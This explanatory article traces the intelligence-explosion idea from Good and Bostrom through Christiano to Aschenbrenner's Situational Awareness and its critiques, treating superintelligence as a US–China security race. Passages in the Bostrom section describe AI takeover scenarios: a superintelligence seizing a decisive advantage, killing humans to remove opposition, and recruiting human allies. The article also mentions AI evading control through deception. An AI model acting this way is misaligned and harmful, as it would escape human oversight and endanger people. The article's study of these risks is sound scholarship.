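# The intelligence explosion as a national-security question since 2024

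## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is a decisive strategic advantage?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to improve AI themselves, the improved systems do the research better still, and progress soon becomes much faster than human researchers could make it. The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time it interested mainly mathematicians, philosophers and a small community of AI-safety researchers, whose greatest fear was that people would lose control of the AI they had built. Since June 2024 a growing number of writers, analysts and officials, most of them American, have treated it as a matter of national security. They think the first state to go through the explosion could gain overwhelming power over all the others, and that the United States and China are therefore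 in a contest that neither can accept losing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and much depends on how long it lasts.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats this article as the source of the basic argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can.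 Human intelligence "would be left far behind", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes a forecast as well: Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. The argument survives the missed date, but it has a hole that the date helps to show. Good left open how much better each new design would be and how long each round would take. If every generation brought half the improvement of the one before, the process would level off, and there would be no explosion at all.

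People who quote Good's "last invention" line often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the missing question of speed in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Katja Grace led an online reading group through it, and the group's notes on the fourth chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), give Bostrom's model in one line:

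Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so making the system smarter also increases the effort going into improving it.

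The equation allows very different outcomes, depending on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose that after crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. In the simplest case, where recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, though in practice some physical limit would take over first. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves only at a steady pace, even though it does all the work on itself. An explosion therefore requires both a feedback loop and improvements that stay easy to find.

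Bostrom thought AI capabilities might increase rapidly. A project could buy many times more hardware, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet, or a single missing insight might be the only remaining obstacle. He distinguished a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. Later writers use a narrower scale, on which "fast" usually means months or less and "slow" means years or more.

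The reading group's notes were sceptical, and their best point was that a project has to supply most of its own inputs to reach crossover, which very few projects have come near doing. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% quicker to use. If its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working time, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times faster, which is a negligible feedback loop. One commenter added that an AI would hardly reach human level with the internet still unread, since any developer would have used such an easily available resource long before. This is a fair description of what happened. Companies trained language models on a large part of the public web while the models were still well short of a competent professional, so that gain was used up early.

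### Who gets the advantage

*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the next chapter of Bostrom's book, which asks whether one project could dictate the future if the takeoff is fast. A decisive strategic advantage is a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether anyone gets one depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, which was a few months to a few years in the historical cases Bostrom looked at. Such a lead hardly matters if the takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the leader finishes before the rival starts. Even when the two takeoffs overlap, a rival that started slightly later may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, because most of the gain comes at the end.

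Whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on whom it is used against. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Members of Grace's reading group cited the Spanish conquests, in which a few hundred men under Cortés and then a few hundred under Pizarro brought down empires of millions. Others replied that smallpox and large numbers of local allies had contributed heavily to the victories. Years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this strengthened the comparison, since an AI seeking power would find human allies too.

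The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The concept is much broader than tyranny and includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom saw real benefits in a good singleton, including an end to dangerous arms races. He also wrote that a singleton set up in advance could prevent a single state, elite group or individual from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else.

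From the beginning, states were one of several candidates for gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If the last steps to superintelligence needed only a few clever ideas on top of published research, a small company might take them. The people who built the system might not control it. Governments that saw an explosion coming might monitor the leading projects or take them over. But Bostrom thought they might equally fail to notice, and a small project designed for secrecy would be hard to find.

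Of the possible holders of a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom worried most about the AI itself. He concluded that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains his reasoning with the example of the atomic bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to take over the world. It instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union refused because it expected to lose every vote in the new body. People are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI may not share that caution, or the moral scruples and fear of mutiny that restrain a human government. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's notes on the following chapter, describes how such a takeover might end, with the AI carrying out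 its plan openly and perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

This set the priorities of AI-safety research for a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. On this view, superintelligence will solve the remaining problems if alignment succeeds, and humanity will permanently lose its power if it fails. The later national-security argument kept most of Bostrom's mechanism but assumed that operators could keep a superintelligence under control, which made it important which country they worked for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) separates a "dominance" doctrine, in which the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power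 over its rivals, from an "extinction" doctrine, in which humanity loses control of it. The two doctrines largely agree on how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it.

### The case for a slower takeoff

By the late 2010s many safety researchers had stopped expecting AI capabilities to jump within days. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a more gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before AGI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. That version would transform the economy and armed forces almost as much as AGI would, so the world will have changed enormously before the most powerful systems arrive.

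Christiano also proposed a test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one, which AI Impacts, a research group, lists alongside Bostrom's three speeds. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires about 19%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, but unlike a fast one, it would give several years of unmistakable warning.

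Those years make a decisive lead look unlikely. In a guest note to Grace's summary, Christiano argued in 2014 that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a better method still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would give it only a modest share of world output, and a thousandfold jump would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. If a firm did pull ahead economically, the state would be more likely to confiscate the firm's assets than the firm would be to seize the state's.

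The size of the jump needed depends heavily on the starting budget. With a hundred billion dollars, a hundredfold jump has the same effect. Christiano also allowed for an exception that later became central. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a minor resource to the most important one, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them.

By 2023, a good deal of opinion had moved to a middle position. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to the point where it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2100, Davidson put about 10% on a takeoff of under three months, 25% on under a year and 50% on under three years. Three years is much longer than a fast takeoff by Bostrom's standard, but it is about as long as a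 large government department needs to buy a new computer system. Kokotajlo had already argued, in a 2019 post, that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage, because a fixed lead in time gives a bigger advantage when progress speeds up. If one year brings as much progress as ten years used to, a one-year lead is like a ten-year lead before. The arithmetic is correct, but the leader would have to keep its methods secret for the whole year, and leading AI developers have not been good at keeping secrets.

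### Early warnings about a race

Some of the people who developed these ideas saw early that the prospect of a decisive lead could itself do damage. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 working paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, which slows it down. The team with the highest score for skill minus care wins, and the more care the winner took, the likelier the world is to escape disaster. Adding teams can make the outcome worse, and so can enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another succeed. More surprisingly, so can information about rivals, because a leader who sees one close behind has little room for precautions. The model is very simple and assumes that care always slows a team down, but it shows that a reckless race can happen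 even if nobody wants one.

In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Such talk can push developers and governments to cut corners on safety, and it discourages cooperation, even if the supposed rival is not racing.

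In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state arms out of fear and its neighbour, unable to be sure the weapons are for defence, arms as well. Both end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted a fight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same laboratories and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

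The other idea is securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed at length in a 1998 book. A leader or expert presents an issue as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or suspended rules, come to seem justified. The concept describes only how an issue comes to seem urgent, and some of the threats it covers are real.

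### Washington in early 2024

By then, American policy treated AI as a security issue to some degree, but it was concerned with ordinary AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI or to defend itself against AI-enabled threats. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing military modernisation and human rights abuses, and it tightened the rules a year later. The aim was to lead in a technology that, like semiconductors or jet engines, mattered for weapons, intelligence and industry.

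President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to the older safety worries. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The dangers it listed included help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and AI that evades human control through deception. It did not discuss superintelligence, or what would happen if another country built it first. In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy. One of its many recommendations was that congressional committees work with federal agencies to define AGI better and to find out how likely it was and how dangerous it would be.

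## What did the Situational Awareness essays argue?

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where AI was heading. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He argued that whichever country built superintelligence first could defeat any other, that the United States had to be that country, and that its government would end up directing the work. Hardly any step in the argument was new, but Aschenbrenner put the steps in order, attached numbers and dates to them, and presented the result as a problem of national defence.

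The title comes from Aschenbrenner's belief that only a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen. Less than three weeks after the essays appeared, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted that claim in a numbered list of their main points, so the argument reached readers well outside the AI-safety community.

### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document. The company regarded this as leaking sensitive information. An Aalborg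 University course page that assigns part of the essays adds that he had raised security concerns before he was fired.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essays to bet on the same thesis. According to Aalborg's page, the fund is called Situational Awareness LP and manages over $1.5 billion. One chapter of the essays ends by saying that the market has not come close to pricing in what the argument means for the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC. He probably believes his forecast, since he has bet money on it, but he also gains if other investors come to believe it.

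### From GPT-4 to an automated researcher

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his argument on a method he calls "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. He measures progress in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For about fifteen years, developers had increased the compute used to train leading AI systems by half an order of magnitude (a little over threefold) a year. Better algorithms had also reduced the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, the two trends increase effective compute about tenfold a year.

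OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely keep a story going for a few sentences. GPT-4, released in 2023, beat most students at school-leaving exams. Aschenbrenner estimated that 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute separated the two models, and he expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027. His best guess was 5, a 100,000-fold increase. He described this as four years of growth, but four years at tenfold a year would give only a 10,000-fold increase. His figure makes more sense if the count begins when GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027.

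The hardware trend was easy to check, but the algorithmic trend was harder because leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. For the latter, Aschenbrenner relied on a study of image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2021 and a newer estimate for language models by the research group Epoch AI. He acknowledged that the newer estimate had wider error bars.

His third source of progress is "unhobbling", which means removing the obvious limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately. Letting them work through it step by step greatly improved their answers without making the model bigger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the same effect on a set of practical computer tasks. The raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI first released completed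 20%, and by mid-2024 better training and tools had raised the figure to nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains to come from giving models more time to think. In 2024 a model could coherently use a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on an answer, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. Several million tokens would correspond to months of work. If a model could also operate a computer as an employee does, and absorb a company's documents and past conversations, it would become what he called a "drop-in remote worker", able to do jobs including that of an AI researcher.

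Aschenbrenner saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same data helps only up to a point. He guessed that progress would continue, partly because people in the industry were optimistic and partly because of AlphaGo, the program that learned Go from expert games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Language models needed some equivalent of that second stage, and he could not say what it would be.

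An addendum to the chapter explains why Aschenbrenner put so much of the probability of AGI in a single decade. Companies can raise spending on a model from a million dollars to hundreds of billions only once, because the size of the economy then limits further increases. Chip designers will also use up the gains from specialising their chips for AI. If the rapid growth of the 2020s does not produce AGI, he wrote, it could be a long way off.

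### Ten years of research in one

The second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers the intelligence explosion. It begins with the number of AI chips in the world by 2027, which Aschenbrenner put in the tens of millions. At 2024 prices, an hour on one chip cost about a dollar, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a GPT-4 model, so all the chips together could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals nearly 200 million people thinking nonstop. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory. The calculation assumes that a token from an expert-level AI will cost no more than a token from GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's evidence is that GPT-4 cost about as much at launch as the much weaker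 GPT-3 had when it launched.

Aschenbrenner claimed that a million times more labour would make research ten times faster, an estimate he considered conservative. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress is five orders of magnitude. Making that progress in one year would be another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from systems as good as expert researchers.

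Aschenbrenner considered compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. Machine-learning ideas have to be tested, and adding 100 million researchers would not add any chips. He argued that the new researchers could test ideas on small models first, and that by 2027 "small" would mean the size of GPT-4. They could also check every experiment for mistakes before running it, which colleagues at AI companies told him would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Having read the whole literature, they would waste fewer runs on bad ideas.

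Aschenbrenner found an objection from his friend James Bradbury hard to dismiss. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the best models, which Bradbury attributed to their lack of compute. This suggests that extra researchers might not help much without more compute. Aschenbrenner replied that there are fewer good academics than it seems, that most had not been working on language models, and that they do not know what the companies know. All of this may be true, but lack of compute could still be the main reason.

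A second difficulty is that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be much harder to automate than the rest. Aschenbrenner thought this would cause a delay of a couple of years at most, and he gave an alternative schedule in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, threefold a year later and tenfold in 2028 or 2029.

The third is that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the number of people working on them at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort yields a hundredfold improvement, and that improvement yields a hundred times more automated effort, the process sustains itself. But this estimate counts only the growth in researchers. By his own figures, training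 compute also grew a hundredfold in those four years, so some of the progress he credits to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. The supply of chips could not grow nearly as much during an explosion that lasts a year. His fallback argument was that a millionfold increase in labour should bring several orders of magnitude of progress even if the process then fizzles out.

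He concluded that the step from automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems would probably take about a year. He thought it might take a few years or only a few months, but he considered an overnight explosion implausible.

### From research to military power

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* in *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war, destroying over 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent scientists to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

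He believed the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He offered no calculations for any of this, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't cover the most important case, a nuclear-armed opponent.

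### The trillion-dollar cluster and the open door

Growth on this scale requires enormous construction. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projects the size of the largest group of chips used to train a single model, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time.

| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
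| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2030 cluster in the last row would take more than a fifth of American electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought power would be the tightest constraint, ahead of chips and money, but that the United States could overcome it with natural gas. About 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster, and 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. He wrote that the real obstacles were permits, environmental reviews and the companies' own climate promises. He worried most that the clusters would be built in Middle Eastern monarchies offering cheap power, where rulers could seize them or let someone copy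 what was inside.

*Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is about the theft of AI models and the methods used to build them. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner most feared that China would steal an automated researcher just before the intelligence explosion and start an explosion of its own. He thought weights would matter most in a few years, but that the companies were already leaking their algorithmic secrets, including the methods they hoped would overcome the shortage of data. He considered these secrets as valuable as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He wrote that unless security improved, the key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

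Aschenbrenner had some evidence that security at the AI laboratories was poor. Google DeepMind, which he thought might be the best protected of them, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 would give some chance of stopping a determined major power. According to American prosecutors, a Google engineer had taken confidential AI code by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDF files. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, staff vetted and constantly monitored, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He accepted that this would slow research, but argued that a country moving at 90% speed with its secrets intact is better off than one whose rivals get everything at once. But no company has much reason to accept a 10% slowdown on its own, and he doubted that any company could keep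 out a major intelligence service without the government's help.

### Why a lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner considered controlling superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem. The *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion and that failure could be catastrophic. Companies mostly trained their models by having people rate the answers, which stops working once people can no longer tell whether an answer is good. Aschenbrenner nevertheless said he was "not a doomer". He expected people to get through the explosion safely with a lot of work, much of it done by AI, if there was enough time.

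The size of the lead over China determines whether developers can pause for safety without losing the race. Suppose that halfway through the intelligence explosion they see signs that their next system may not be trustworthy, and want to stop for six months. With a two-year lead, they can stop and still be 18 months ahead. But if they lead by only two months, stopping means that China gets superintelligence first, so they will carry on and hope the system is safe. Aschenbrenner therefore treated guarding secrets, which protects the lead, as a safety measure. His reasoning resembles the 2013 racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

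The argument has some weaknesses. A lead gives the leader time to be careful but doesn't require it to be, and competition among American companies could use up that time just as competition from a Chinese rival would. Aschenbrenner gave this as one of his reasons for wanting a single national effort. He also noted that a country about to lose permanently would be strongly tempted to attack the leader's data centres while it still could. A long lead may therefore raise the risk of war while lowering the risk of an AI accident.

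Aschenbrenner had little faith in an AI treaty. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely limit their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. With AI, he argued, a secret head start of a few months might be decisive, so neither side could trust the other to keep its word. He thought the time for a deal would come once the United States was clearly going to win. It could then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept because it had no better option.

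### The Project

The chapter *The Project* in *Situational Awareness* predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner did not think a private company would be allowed to finish developing the technology. He compared the change he expected in official attitudes to March 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. In its early days, the government made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000.

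Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation. This might be a joint venture in which the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge and Congress pays for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join, much as Britain pooled its nuclear work with America's during the Second World War. Countries outside the alliance would get civilian benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence programmes. He expected the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

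Aschenbrenner insists that the chapter's main claim is a prediction and not a recommendation, but he spends most of the chapter giving reasons why the Project would be a good thing. He argues that a company cannot keep out Chinese spies, that nobody elected its chief executive, who with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, only that it would be better than leaving superintelligence to startups.

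### The argument as premises

The whole case can be put in nine premises.

1. Effective compute will grow about tenfold a year until the end of 2027, while unhobbling turns chatbots into agents. (Forecast)
2. AI will therefore be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. (Forecast)
3. Millions of automated researchers will make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence will follow by about 2030. (Forecast)
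4. A country with superintelligence can overpower any country without it, including a nuclear power, even if its lead is only a year or two. (Claim about power)
5. China can draw level by building faster and stealing American methods. (Claim about power)
6. No treaty will hold while a few months' secret head start could decide the outcome. (Claim about power)
7. Developers can learn to control superintelligence if they have time, and only a comfortable lead will give them that time. (Forecast)
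8. It is much better for the United States and its democratic allies to hold this power than for the Chinese Communist Party. (Value judgement)
9. Within a democracy, the elected government should command it, and not the head of a company. (Value judgement)

*Situational Awareness* concludes that the United States should secure its laboratories, build the computing clusters at home, reach superintelligence well ahead of China under government direction, and then offer its rivals a settlement.

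Nearly all the quantitative evidence in the essays is for the first three premises. The claims about power rest mostly on historical analogy. Premise 7 needs more support than it gets, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which government owns it. In defense of premise 8, Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know which values were right and preferred a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. A dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would never have to correct his. Aschenbrenner's argument is more careful than claiming that American values are better.

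### What became of Bostrom's version

Aschenbrenner kept the feedback loop and the decisive advantage from earlier accounts of an intelligence explosion, and even their comparison with Cortés and Pizarro. The explosion he describes takes about a year, which counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. The chapter on it opens with I. J. Good's lines about the ultraintelligent machine but leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile.

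That omission suits the essays. Bostrom thought the most likely user of a decisive advantage was the AI itself. Aschenbrenner allowed for this, writing that there was a "real possibility" of losing control, but he gave far more space to the Chinese government. The essays also have no role for a small secretive project, since only a few organisations can afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Bostrom thought governments might fail to notice an explosion coming, but Aschenbrenner was sure that Washington would notice and act, though rather late.

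Aschenbrenner also added dates to the argument, which Bostrom's book had not done. A forecast for 2027 gives officials a reason to act this year, which a discussion of what would happen if a takeoff were fast does not, but the forecast can also turn out to be wrong.

### The first technical replies

In the best-known early critique of the essays, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare, August 2024), Trent Kannegieter argued that the forecast of AGI by 2027 depended on several leaps of faith.

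"Situational Awareness" compares GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, though Aschenbrenner conceded that such comparisons were "difficult and flawed". GPT-4 could write in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but it could not be left alone with a customer. A teenager can learn to drive and can probably be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Compute can be measured, but there is no such measure for the level of a high-school student. If GPT-4 was not really at that level, another jump of the same size might not produce an AI at the level of a researcher. Aschenbrenner's best defence is that his argument requires AI to be good only at AI research, which a model could manage while still being unable to drive.

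Kannegieter's second objection was that language models match patterns and do not reason. He pointed out that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten multiplications of five-digit numbers right, and that the best program scored 43% on a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. Within weeks, OpenAI released the first of its models trained to think at length before answering, which was close to what the essays had predicted under the name "unhobbling". Failures like the ones he cited soon stopped being good evidence of what AI could not do.

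Kannegieter had a stronger case on data at the time, because much expert knowledge has never been written down and AI-generated text may be a poor substitute for text about the real world. Aschenbrenner's answer was essentially that he trusted well-paid people to find a way. Kannegieter also noticed a problem with the AlphaGo analogy. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which makes it possible to measure whether the program has improved, but most work has no such score. The essays do not resolve this problem, though it is less serious for AI research than for many other jobs, because an experiment with a new algorithm often produces a numerical score.

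The largest gap in the essays concerned reliability. Kannegieter found only one use in 165 pages of the word "hallucination", the usual term for false claims that a model states confidently. An automated researcher that makes up even a small share of its results, and then builds on them, will soon produce nothing of value. Aschenbrenner expected further training to teach models to check their own work, and he expected automated researchers to spend the equivalent of decades looking for bugs. But he did not estimate how low the error rate must be before a machine can work for months without supervision, or when models would reach that rate.

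Kannegieter did not claim that any of these problems was permanent. AI researchers in the survey he cited gave even odds that their own work would be automated by about 2060, so AGI in the mid-2030s would still arrive much earlier than most of them expected. But ten extra years would give researchers time to work on safety and governments time to build some trust, and would remove the case for desperate measures such as nationalising laboratories or excluding foreign scientists. The essays' forecasts have since had a mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found them more convincing on computing and energy than on what governments would do.

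## Would the first state to reach superintelligence gain a decisive advantage?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on faster research turning into power over other countries. If AI makes research ten times faster, which is a large assumption, then by Kokotajlo's arithmetic a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, a long time in weapons technology. But the rival would still be only six calendar months behind, and the advantage might disappear before the leader could build anything with it.

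### What six months are worth

Suppose one country automates its research on 1 January and its rival on 1 July. In those six months, the leader does research that would have taken five years at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader stood in January. The table shows how the gap then changes under different assumptions, measured in years of research at the old pace.

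| What happens from 1 July | Gap on 1 July | Gap six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue at ten times normal speed | 5 years | 5 years |
| The rival copies the leader's methods and moves twice as fast as the leader | 5 years | none |
| The rival steals a three-month-old copy of the leader's model | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| The leader hits a physical bottleneck and drops back to normal speed | 5 years | 6 months |

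Copying can be faster than discovery because the rival can skip the ideas that failed. A rival that steals the leader's model gets its abilities at once, but needs enough chips to run as many copies as the leader does, or the gap will widen again. The leader might also be slowed by a bottleneck, such as a chip factory that takes years to build however good the design is. The rival would then keep its speed until it met the same bottleneck half a year later, narrowing the gap in the meantime.

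Believers in the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expect the leader's advantage to keep growing because the AI doing the research keeps improving. If the leader's research speed rose from ten to a hundred times normal, a six-month lead would be worth fifty years of research at the normal speed. A lead stays that valuable only while progress stays that fast, and every intelligence explosion eventually reaches some limit. A leader that wanted permanent dominance would have to use its advantage before then, most likely by stopping the rival's AI programme through force or threats.

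In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggested that the first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage within months, possibly even before it had deployed its systems widely. He thought these systems could shut down older militaries by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with swarms of small drones, or design diseases that target particular ethnic groups.

In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level that planners would otherwise expect at the end of that submarine's working life. But to find submarines, a country would still have to manufacture the sensors, place them across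 the oceans and keep them working while the other side tried to remove them.

### From the Gulf War to robot factories

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, although an attacker normally needs three to five times the strength of a dug-in defender. Yet it lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust, none of which, as Aschenbrenner says, was godlike.

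The comparison shows how much a lead in working weapons is worth. The coalition's soldiers had trained with equipment built years earlier. On 1 July, the leader in the table has five years of extra knowledge but no weapons built with it. If those weapons take three years to build, the rival has three years to steal the designs, prepare its defences or attack first.

Amadori and colleagues collected the capabilities that could supposedly produce a decisive advantage. They include new weapons of mass destruction, defences against existing ones, tightly coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines", which would make all information from the battlefield untrustworthy. Most of these need a lot of new hardware, so the proposals also rely on AI automating industry and greatly increasing production.

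Aschenbrenner thought economic growth might reach tens of percent a year once robots could do physical work, and that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf those of the countries left behind. An economy growing 30% a year becomes nearly fourteen times as large in ten years. But if two equal economies both grow at that rate and one starts six months earlier, the leader ends up only about 14% larger. A short lead would bring economic dominance only if the leader grew much faster than 30% a year or prevented its rival from following.

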